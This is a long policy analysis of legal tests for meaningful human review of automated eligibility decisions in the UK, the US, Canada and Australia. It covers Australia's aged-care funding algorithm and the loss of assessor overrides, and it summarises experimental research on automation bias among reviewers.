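The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. The official website lists the UK GDPR under its original title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive. The official notes to *Automated individual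 decision-making* (2018), the equivalent rules for law enforcement, give the same date.

The new rules are generally more permissive. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as describing a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Under these safeguards, the applicant can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

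This relaxation does little for decisions about assistive technology. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* explains that the rules are easier only where a decision uses no sensitive data, and health data is sensitive. An automated decision that relies even partly on health data still needs either explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest.

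The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it says that for human involvement to be meaningful, the person should:

1. review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence that outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
4. have enough training to understand the tool's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
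5. take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects this involvement in every decision, before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system or entering data does not count, so the retailers' staff who submit applications to BOSCO would not qualify as reviewers. The reviews that New Zealand offers after someone objects would come too late to count as involvement in the original decision, though they might serve as the human intervention that applicants can ask for afterwards.

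Spot checks are not enough either, because some decisions go unchecked. Under the plan suggested earlier for the invented assistive-technology programme, staff would review all recommended refusals and a random 10% of approvals, so nobody would open the files of 6,300 approved applicants. The draft treats both approving and refusing access to a public service as significant decisions. Those 6,300 approvals would therefore be solely automated decisions using health data, and a UK programme would have to find a legal basis for them before it started.

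The draft is less demanding about fixed rules. The ICO says that a system makes no decision if it merely applies a simple rule set by a person, such as a shop's rule to accept only certain payment cards. This exception is sensible for payment cards, but an agency could stretch it to cover an elaborate set of eligibility rules like BOSCO's. The ICO's example of an automated benefit decision involves profiling, so it does not settle whether applying a complicated set of fixed rules counts as an automated decision.

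The ICO's new guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The older version remains available, but the ICO plans to withdraw it once the new one is final, as it explains in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A statutory code will follow, which Arnold & Porter expect courts will have to take into account. The government can also make regulations declaring that certain arrangements do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. Meanwhile, the ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

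The UK's safeguards, like the GDPR's, apply only when a decision lacks meaningful human involvement, so an agency that wrongly believes its review is meaningful will fail to offer applicants the safeguards they are owed. Offering the same four safeguards to everyone would take little extra work where an agency already hears appeals, and it would protect applicants if the agency is wrong about its reviewers.

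### California and Colorado

The California privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology apply to businesses above certain thresholds, so they do not apply to public agencies. They cover decisions to provide or deny healthcare, housing, employment, financial services and educational opportunities. A private clinic's decision about equipment could fall under healthcare. The education category covers admissions, credentials, suspensions and expulsions, so it does not obviously include extra time in an examination, which in the US falls mainly under disability law.

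The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they define the human involvement that keeps a tool out of this category. A reviewer must know how to interpret the tool's output and use it to make the decision. They must review and analyse that output together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision. They must also have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. This definition is narrower than the UK's draft guidance, but businesses can check their compliance more easily because it is a single closed list.

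A business that uses a covered tool must tell people about it beforehand, explain on request how the tool reached its result, and usually let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties.

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, covering consequential decisions in areas such as healthcare, education, insurance and essential government services. It gave people a right to appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. In August 2025, after failing to agree on a rewrite, legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. Later amendments may have changed that date or the duties in the 2024 text.

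### US federal agencies and Canada

No general federal statute in the United States defines human review of automated decisions. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which replaced OMB's earlier rules in April 2025. It concerns "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights or their access to government services. Agencies had a year to adopt its minimum practices, which include testing, an impact assessment, staff training and suitable human oversight. People affected should also have timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

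Unlike California's regulations, the memorandum does not set out what an overseer has to read or know. It binds federal agencies, but state governments make many of the decisions on American benefits, such as those in Nevada's unemployment appeals.

Martin and colleagues want safeguards to grow with a tool's autonomy. They criticised the rules that M-25-21 replaced for relying on a single threshold, under which any tool that affected people's rights triggered a whole set of procedures. M-25-21 uses a different label but keeps the single threshold. Martin and colleagues also show how a right to opt out can make everyone wait longer. If many claimants opt out of software that only checks forms for blank entries, the agency has to run two systems side by side, which slows service for all claimants.

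Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has been in force since 2019 and binds federal departments, but not the provinces. It covers tools that help officials decide as well as tools that decide alone. Before using a tool, a department fills in a questionnaire that places the tool at one of four impact levels, ranging from slight and brief effects to severe and irreversible ones. The tool may decide without a person at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Applicants are entitled to notice, an explanation and information about how to challenge the result.

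For assistive technology, the level depends largely on how the department answers the questionnaire. It could describe the refusal of a wheelchair as reversible, since the applicant can appeal, and arrive at level II. It could also consider that someone without a suitable chair may lose a job or some of their strength while the appeal is pending, which would point to level III. The second answer seems more realistic, but the department chooses which one to give. The Directive is clear about who must make the decision at the higher levels, but gives much less detail on how closely that person must examine the case.

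### One reviewer under three tests

A hypothetical reviewer works at an organisation that provides assistive technology. Her screen shows the applicant's name and the tool's recommendation. She spends two minutes on each case and has never overridden the tool. The table applies the GDPR regulators' test, the UK draft guidance and California's definition to her review, assuming for comparison that all three apply to her employer.

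| Fact about the review | GDPR guidelines | UK draft guidance | California regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees no evidence about the applicant | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| She spends two minutes | No minimum time | No minimum time | No minimum time |
| She has never overridden the tool | Suggests she applies it routinely | Suggests she has no actual impact | Not part of the definition |
| Her authority and training are unknown | Needs authority and competence | Needs both | Needs authority and must know how to interpret the output |

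Her review fails all three tests because each requires the reviewer to consider relevant information beyond the recommendation, and she has none. More time, training or a written power to override would not help, because there is nothing else on the screen to read. The organisation would have to treat its decisions as automated.

The answer is less certain if the organisation gives her the full file and she still spends two minutes on each case. That may be enough time to confirm that an applicant lives in the area, but not to compare a therapist's report with a doctor's notes and judge whether someone needs a powered wheelchair. In the invented programme, reviewing all 3,000 recommended refusals at this speed would take 100 hours a year instead of 1,500. A regulator would probably be suspicious of that, but none of the tests sets a minimum review time.

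Her record of never overriding is also hard to interpret without knowing how many cases she has seen. In the invented programme, 15% of the recommended refusals are wrong. A reviewer who caught every error would still have a 44% chance of finding nothing to override in her first five refusals. After 20 refusals, that chance would fall to about 4%, and a record of no overrides would start to look like evidence that she isn't checking. If the tool were much more accurate, it would take far more refusals to tell.

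The tests may also lead to different results here. California's definition concerns what the reviewer knows, examines and has the power to do, so a reviewer who studies every file and always agrees with the tool can satisfy it. The UK draft also considers the reviewer's actual impact on the outcome, and the European guidelines warn against applying recommendations routinely. Under either, a long record without overrides would count against her. If another company supplied the recommendations, the SCHUFA ruling could make that company's output an automated decision in its own right, however carefully she read the file.

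The ICO tells organisations to record how the person was involved in each decision. For this reviewer, a useful record would show which documents she opened and why she agreed with the tool, because a log of only her name and when she clicked wouldn't show whether she reviewed the case carefully or not at all.

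## Giving reviewers the power to change the result

The legal tests in Europe, the UK and California all include whether a reviewer has the power to change the decision. In Australia's aged care system, trained assessors interview applicants and enter their answers into software, which sets the level of funding. Since November 2025, assessors have had no power to change that level, even when they think it is wrong.

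The money comes from Support at Home, a federal programme that pays for care so that older people can stay out of residential homes. About 1.1 million older Australians get care through the home support system, according to Orange City Life.

### How the Integrated Assessment Tool sets funding and priority

The assessor works through the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire containing 11 clinical instruments that measure things such as mobility, cognition and depression. The assessor uses the instruments that apply to the person, and an algorithm turns the answers into a funding level. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, describes three layers in the algorithm:

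1. what the person is able to do;
2. how well the help they already have meets their needs;
3. "compounding factors", which make this person's care more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

The result is one of eight levels of Support at Home, a place in a separate, more basic programme, or a finding that the person does not qualify for ongoing support at home. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* puts the lowest level at A$10,731 a year and the highest at A$78,106. A person placed one level too low loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money.

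The tool's algorithm is partly a statistical model, although the ANAO calls it rules-based. Its third layer uses regression equations, which give each factor a weight estimated from data. The Aged Care Rules, which set the criteria for each level, spell out the first two layers but omit the equations. One official argued in an email that the algorithm was not a black box because independent experts could examine it, but that would not have helped an older person work out their own level from the published rules.

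According to Hindustan Times, the best way to build such an algorithm is to record what care people receive and whether it serves them well. The developers instead had experts use people's answers to estimate how much support they would need, so the algorithm can at best reproduce those estimates. Errors in the 11 instruments also compound when an algorithm combines them, according to the article, but this isn't always true because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Still, even a small error can put someone in the wrong level if they are near the boundary between two.

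Support at Home pays for assistive technology and home modifications separately from the eight levels. Home modifications have a lifetime cap of $15,000, which moving someone to a higher level would not raise. The Community Affairs References Committee's *Commonwealth Home Support Programme to the Support at Home Program* (2025) lists this cap among the subjects of an inquiry. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) explains that the assessor still helps to prepare the person's support plan and can approve some services, but only within the algorithm's limits.

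### How assessors lost the override

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early official guidance had promised assessors an override. A new Aged Care Act took effect on 1 November 2025. The department scheduled a revised assessment manual for release the day before and prepared talking points for staff to use when phoning the assessment organisations about it.

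The revised manual let assessors override the algorithm only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. They could no longer move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The software still had an override button and still prompted assessors for a reason. The department planned to monitor how often assessors used the button and to raise any use outside the new limits with their employers through contract management.

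The talking points describe the change as a clarification. Yet officials prepared for a question that began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and asked how anyone could know the algorithm would get the outcome right. The suggested answer was that the algorithm was built on more than 22,000 assessments. Officials also expected to be asked whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. The answer was no, although assessors could choose culturally appropriate instruments.

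The 22,000 assessments come from a three-month trial in 2023. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the trial data for the department and considered whether they were good enough to build a classification system that would at first run alongside human funding decisions. It said it had not examined whether the system could replace the human decision-maker, and it urged the department to validate the data further. It also found that fewer than 3% of participants completed the depression scale or either of the incontinence scales, probably because few met the conditions for using them, and that assessors seldom used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial.

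The trial is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm can be used without human involvement. Liao also cites evidence from a Senate hearing that nobody trialled the algorithm itself before it was introduced. This is consistent with the department's account, because the 2023 trial collected answers to the tool's questions and did not test funding decisions.

The department restricted overrides mainly for legal reasons. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules prescribes the criteria for each level, and officials read it as ruling out any ongoing level other than the algorithm's. They withheld the legal advice when they released the emails. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the section does not mention overriding, and that nobody suggested such a ban when the rules came before the parliamentary committee he sits on.

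His objection shows how little warning parliament had, but it does not settle the legal question, because criteria can bind an official without mentioning overrides. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later agreed that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the result. An agency that writes a tool's criteria into binding rules should also specify who may depart from them and when. Otherwise, it may unintentionally remove its reviewers' power to change the result.

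### What the review requests show

Older people who disagree with their level have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. Liao reports 989 requests for review since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
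| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained | 65 |

Liao cites no source for these figures, and the last row is the 606 finalised requests minus the total of the four outcomes given. The department either affirmed or changed its decision in 224 requests, and it changed 59% of those decisions. If the 65 unexplained requests also ended in one of those two ways, the share changed could be between 46% and 68%.

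These percentages don't measure the algorithm's error rate, because they cover only people who asked for a review. People mostly ask when they think their level is too low, and someone whose level is too high has reason not to. Asking also takes the energy to meet a 28-day deadline, or a relative who can do it for them, so the frailest people may be missing. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If it kept up that pace, fewer than 1% of the people assessed after November asked for a review.

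The nearly sixfold rise is also hard to interpret. Worse decisions could explain it, but so could a new programme and months of critical press coverage.

The reviews may be better evidence about the answers than about the algorithm. The department's own reviewers presumably must also follow section 81-10, so they would change a level mainly by correcting the information behind it. Someone with accurate answers but too low a level would then lose the review and be counted among the 92 affirmed decisions.

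### The Ombudsman's report and the government's reply

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) argued that agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions. It appeared in September 2025, weeks before assessors lost the override. In April 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation into the Integrated Assessment Tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation.

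Anderson published his report on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports his central finding that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The public could not find out how answers led to results. The department had also failed to follow two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated government scheme that miscalculated many welfare debts. One called for plain-language explanations, a route to review and publication of the algorithms, and the other for a body to audit automated decisions.

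The ombudsman also criticised the department for not checking whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications their work required, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. He said the department had given the impression that its trials and consultations covered the current tool, when they covered earlier versions and earlier legislation. According to Social Mag, the department also made too little use of complaints to detect faults.

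Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often people received a wrong one, but Orange City Life reports that he considered many of the outcomes inappropriate. That view probably rests on complaints, such as one from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) also lists flaws in the tool among the problems that hasten older people's decline. These are good reasons to measure the algorithm's accuracy, but not a substitute for doing so. An independent clinical study might find that most levels are right and the errors cluster in a few conditions, or that the algorithm consistently sets funding too low.

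The most important of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law to let assessment delegates, the officials who formally approve each classification, substitute their own decision if the algorithm's result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases.

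The government has made several smaller changes. In June 2026 it created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. In July it announced that assessors could refer results to the department if they thought them wrong. On 6 October it published information about the classification algorithm, though Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce people's results. A review route for exceptional circumstances is due to begin in January 2027, and an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year.

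The Senate tried to go further on 2 July 2026 by passing a bill to restore overrides. Hansard (2026) lists the bill's second reading for that day, and the Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) names the Greens, the Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock as its sponsors. The bill would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result on clinical grounds and require decision notices to explain how the tool was used. It would also allow a new assessment for anyone assessed since November 2025 who believed the algorithm was wrong.

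Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the minister, Sam Rae, responded by promising his own mechanism. According to Aged Care Insite (2026), the bill then stalled in the House of Representatives, where the governing Labor party has a majority and moved to shut down debate.

In November, a Senate committee returned to the subject in an interim report with 19 recommendations. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* says the committee wants the law changed immediately so that a person can intervene at the point of assessment. Older people would then not have to accept a wrong level before contesting it. Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* adds that the government's recent priority mechanism for people with complex needs had been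 criticised as too inflexible at that stage.

### Approval without amendment in the disability scheme

A similar dispute concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds assistive technology and other support for disabled Australians. The agency that runs it is introducing I-CAN, an interview-based assessment of support needs, to help set people's budgets. Press reports said staff would not be able to change the budgets that the new system calculates. The agency says a person approves every plan.

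Both accounts could be true. In aged care, a delegate formally makes each classification decision but must adopt the algorithm's level. A disability scheme official who could approve a budget but not change it would be in the same position. The official might notice that a budget leaves out a communication device the person plainly needs, but have no lawful way to add it.

Parliament amended the scheme's 2026 legislation before passing it in August, so some criticisms of the original bill, such as those by Brennan and colleagues, may not apply to the Act. Anyone judging the scheme's human review needs to check the Act for who may change a calculated budget, on what grounds, and whether they can do so before the plan takes effect.

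### Would overrides make decisions less consistent?

The Australian government justifies removing overrides by arguing that people with similar needs should receive similar funding. This is a serious argument, because if one assessor often raises levels and another never does, an older person's care depends on which of them visits. Funding is limited, and Head Topics reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026. If assessors used overrides only to raise levels, those people might wait longer. But the same article cites an MP's claim that the government underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year. The minister attributed the underspending to providers' limited capacity, which suggests that money is not the only constraint.

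The argument assumes that assessors who see the same person enter the same answers. An official advisory body, the Council of Elders (2026), reported that inconsistent training of assessors leads to differing assessments. The algorithm treats identical answers identically, but it passes these differences on to the funding levels. Removing the override eliminates variation in how assessors use it, but not variation in the answers they enter, which is harder for the department to see.

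Making overrides impossible can even increase that variation. Liao notes that assessors can still change the information they enter into the system. An assessor who is sure that a level is wrong may be tempted to describe the person as slightly less steady on their feet and run the algorithm again. Another assessor, more scrupulous or less familiar with the scoring, would leave the answers alone. Funding would then be inconsistent, and the department's data on older people's health would be unreliable.

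Results can be consistent and still wrong, as they were for Spain's electricity discount. The department said it would monitor the algorithm's outcomes, but a list of assigned levels does not show which ones a clinician would dispute. Records of overrides would have shown this, and might have revealed the problem with motor neurone disease before the government had to create a special pathway for it.

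Overrides can also introduce errors, so they reduce the total only if reviewers correct more errors than they make. In the assistive-technology example, where the programme and all figures are invented, 450 of the tool's 3,000 recommended refusals are wrong and 2,550 are right. Suppose reviewers overturn 60% of the wrong refusals and 4% of the right ones. They correct 270 errors and make 102 new ones, so the total falls from 450 to 282. If they instead overturned 12% of the right refusals, they would make 306 new errors and the total would rise to 486.

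With these invented figures, overrides reduce the total number of errors only if reviewers overturn less than about 10.6% of the correct refusals. The agency might accept a higher percentage if wrongly refusing someone a wheelchair does more harm than giving one to somebody who does not quite meet the criteria.

The Australian government could test its argument by having two assessors independently assess the same few hundred people and recording, for each assessment, the algorithm's level and the level the assessor would choose. A panel of clinicians who had not seen either result would then judge what each person needed. If the assessors' own levels disagreed more than the algorithm's and were no closer to the panel's, the government would have good evidence for restricting overrides. If the assessors' levels were closer to the panel's, its rule would make decisions more consistent but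 give people the wrong amount of care.

### Four ways to change a result

An agency can let the reviewer override the tool freely or only with written reasons. It can also have the reviewer refer disputed cases to a senior officer, or offer a new assessment with the same tool.

The table compares these options for the 450 wrong refusals in the assistive-technology programme. The programme and all the figures are invented. We assume that reviewers notice every wrong refusal, and that 150 result from incorrect questionnaire answers and the other 300 from criteria that do not fit the applicant's circumstances.

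| Form of power | Errors it could correct | Extra time per case | Extra hours for all 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full override | 450 | None | 0 |
| Override with written reasons | 450 | 10 minutes | 75 |
| Referral to a senior officer | 450 | 1 hour | 450 |
| Reassessment with the same tool | 150 | 2 hours | 900 |

A full override is the quickest way for a reviewer to change a result, but the agency cannot tell whether the reviewer spotted an error or felt sorry for the applicant. If twenty reviewers override the tool for the same good reason, nobody learns that the tool needs fixing.

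Requiring reviewers to give written reasons for overrides solves much of this problem and takes little time. It also makes overriding more work than agreeing, so the agency should ask for a sentence explaining each confirmed refusal too. Managers should use the reasons to look for faults in the tool before they look for faults in the reviewers. The Australian department planned to monitor overrides through its contracts with assessors' employers, and an assessor who knows that might avoid even the overrides that the manual permits.

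Referral suits the consistency argument best, because a few senior officers can compare cases and apply a common standard. But these officers have not met the applicants, who must wait while their cases are in the queue. Referral achieves little unless the senior officer can depart from the tool's result. Under the escalation procedure the Australian government added in 2026, the algorithm's result still determined funding, according to Liao, and Anderson doubted that the procedure was enough.

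The route planned for January 2027 could have a different weakness, because it is for exceptional circumstances. If the algorithm makes the same mistake about thousands of people with a common condition, their circumstances are not exceptional. A better test would be whether the result fits the evidence about the person, however many others are in the same position.

Reassessment with the same tool helps when somebody entered a wrong answer or the person's condition has changed. Otherwise, the tool will produce the same result again. Reassessment can also be slow. The ANAO reported an average wait of 53.5 days for an aged care assessment in October 2025, not counting assessments in hospital. Someone with a fast-moving disease could be considerably worse by the time the second assessor arrived.

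The agency also has to choose who can override the result. The Senate's bill would give this power to the assessor, who has met the person and seen them try to get out of a chair. But assessors also entered the answers, and they may not notice their own mistakes. Anderson would give the power to the delegate, who can check the case independently but works from the record. Letting either of them override the result would catch more errors, provided the delegate speaks to the assessor before overruling them.

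The grounds for an override also matter. A reviewer can check the evidence to decide whether a result is "clinically inappropriate". The government would be right to worry about the much looser ground "not in the person's best interests", which could justify raising nearly every award because almost anyone would be better off with more care.

The best arrangement for the invented programme is probably to let reviewers override the automated decision on most equipment if they give written reasons, and to also require a senior officer's agreement for items above a set price. The officer should have a few days to respond, after which the reviewer's decision should take effect.

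## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

A reviewer who can override the tool will do so only if she notices that a recommendation is wrong and trusts her own reading of the case. This often fails to happen, for several possible reasons. She may be saving effort, deferring to the tool as an authority, or leaving part of the responsibility to it. She may have anchored on the first answer she saw, or be out of practice at deciding cases herself. The reason matters to whoever runs the review, because a reviewer who never opened the therapist's report has a different problem from one who read it and believed the tool anyway.

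### The flight-simulator experiments

Much of the early evidence on automation bias comes from aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a tool that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

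Eighty students each had to keep a symbol on a moving target, follow an aircraft's position on a map, and press a button whenever a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had a tool that told them when to respond and how. The experimenters said that the gauges and the map were always accurate but the tool was not. Out of 100 events, the tool gave no prompt for six and wrong directions for another six.

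Students who had the tool missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not report (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). When the tool gave wrong directions, students followed them 65% of the time, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted the directions. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six wrong directions.

In a monitoring task with 100 events, students with a tool gave more correct responses on average than students without one (88.67 compared with 83.68). They gained more on the 88 events where the tool was right than they lost on the other 12. The published abstract says that the students without a tool did better, which is true of the events the tool missed but not of all 100 events taken together.

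Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false engine fire alert. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

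Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that airline pilots in an experiment tended to "remember" seeing signs that they would have expected but that were not there. This is a problem for an agency that asks reviewers to write down why they agreed with the tool, because a reviewer could sincerely report having compared two documents when she had opened only one. A log of which documents she opened is better evidence than her explanation.

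### Saving effort or deferring to authority

One explanation is that reviewers don't check carefully, because checking takes attention and seems pointless when the tool is usually right. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an older definition of automation bias as using the tool's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which assumes this explanation. Under the authority explanation, the reviewer sees the conflicting evidence but decides that the computer must be right.

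Skitka tried to separate the two by removing the need to search. Across three further studies, she gave 200 students written scenarios in which information from a computer and a set of gauges conflicted. In one, the computer reported a fire in an aircraft's first engine, while the gauges showed the second engine failing. Across 18 variations, the students learned how reliable each source was and chose which engine to turn off. Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges.

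The students showed no general preference for the computer, averaging 0.01 in the aircraft scenario, −0.01 in one about a car and 0.04 in one about a nuclear power plant. In the aircraft scenario, they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. If the computer's authority were the main reason people accept wrong recommendations, these students should have leaned towards it even with the gauge readings in front of them. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulator had probably not checked the gauges before acting.

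This is good evidence for the effort explanation, but it has limits. The scenarios were imaginary, and the students knew exactly how reliable each source was, which reviewers almost never do. The average in the aircraft scenario also combines two groups, one that favoured the computer and one that favoured the gauges, so authority may still explain how some people behave. In the flight simulator, the students who had the tool said they worked just as hard as those without it. If they saved attention by not watching the gauges, it did not make them better than the others at tracking the target.

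In the car and nuclear scenarios, students also tended to follow whichever source indicated that they should act. In the nuclear scenario, they favoured the computer when it indicated a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and the gauges when they did (−0.38). The flight simulator's tool consistently directed people to act, so a preference for action may explain why they followed some of its wrong directions. In an eligibility review, clicking "confirm" is closer to doing nothing, so the 65% from the simulator may be a poor guide to how often reviewers confirm wrong refusals.

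### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring means starting from the first answer one sees and not moving far enough from it. It can affect even reviewers who do not trust the source. A reviewer who sees "refuse" at the top of the screen may still read the whole file, but look for reasons to refuse and give less weight to everything else.

Skipped checks alone cannot easily explain the results of an experiment with radiologists, who had to look at each image to rate it. According to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

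| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. They might have looked less carefully once they had a suggestion, so effort could still play a part, but anchoring or authority seems a more natural explanation. The experiment cannot separate those two, but researchers could do so by presenting the same suggestion as coming from an AI product, a colleague or an obviously unreliable source. The suggestion should have a similar influence in each case if anchoring is the cause, whereas its influence should depend on the source if the cause is authority.

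The drops in the table are also too large to use as measures of automation bias. They compare cases with right suggestions to cases with wrong ones, but radiologists working without suggestions might also have found the 12 cases difficult. Goddard and colleagues (2012), in a systematic review of mostly medical studies, used unaided clinicians as the comparison and found a much smaller effect. Wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26%. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians working alone were wrong in 20 cases out of 100, wrong advice would bring that to about 25.

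### Shared responsibility and lost practice

People often make less effort in a group. Aviation Today gives the example that they clap less loudly in company than alone. A reviewer may treat the tool as a colleague who has already done part of the job. In the flight simulator, students who felt that the tool took over responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong directions (a correlation of 0.66). So did students who believed it made their responses more accurate (0.59), which fits the authority explanation just as well. The students answered these questions after flying, when they may have been looking for a way to explain their own behaviour.

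Skitka's next experiment tested whether a second person would help, using a similar tool and 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six events the tool failed to flag and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directions, with no significant difference between individuals and pairs. The second person apparently didn't provide a useful check, or dilute responsibility enough to do harm. The second student also had to do multiplication problems, so this was a weak test of a second reviewer, though perhaps a realistic test of a busy supervisor.

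If shared responsibility is the cause, holding people accountable should reduce the errors. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which holding participants responsible for accuracy or overall performance reduced errors. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the tool more often and made fewer errors, regardless of what the researchers had told them. Careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this finding does not show that an agency can produce the same behaviour by telling reviewers they are responsible.

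A reviewer who confirms recommendations for a year may get worse at assessing applicants through lack of practice. The reviewer would then make mistakes even with the tool switched off, which none of the other explanations predicts. Experiments that last an afternoon are too short to detect this loss of skill. Zerilli and colleagues list the gradual loss of manual skills among the problems that decades of research have confirmed, but give no figures for public officials.

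An agency could check for automation bias by having reviewers decide a few cases without the tool every few months. But if reviewers get worse at deciding alone, the gap between their aided and unaided decisions may shrink, and automation bias will seem to be decreasing while applicants are no better off.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, possibly even for the same reviewer. Alberdi (2009) warns that the word "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests a single cause and encourages agencies to respond with training or new procedures that do not address all the causes. On present evidence, failing to check best explains the flight-simulator errors, but it may not explain why a reviewer who reads every file accepts wrong recommendations.

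### What experiments with public officials found

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for automation bias in decisions closer to an agency's work and did not find it. In their first experiment, in the Netherlands, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

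This counts against the idea that computers have a special authority. However, both groups received advice, so it does not show that advice had no effect on people's decisions. If the algorithm and the expert misled participants equally, the experiment would show no automation bias, even though people deciding alone might have made fewer errors.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow a tool's advice mainly when it matches what one already believed. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal over the authorities'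 use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, the result may not hold for officials at other times.

A study of Dutch police officers provides some evidence from people deciding within their own profession. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 officers short scenarios about fleeing suspects. In one, thieves had robbed a cash machine, and the officer had to choose between two places to go. One was near the motorway, because officers had told the researchers that such thieves usually escape that way. An AI system, which the researchers had made up, recommended one of the places, sometimes with a brief explanation.

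Across 294 completed scenarios, officers trusted advice more when it matched professional judgement. They rated their trust in unexplained advice at 5.26 out of 7 if it matched and 4.73 if it did not. Explaining the advice had no significant effect. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it, although the evidence for this was weaker.

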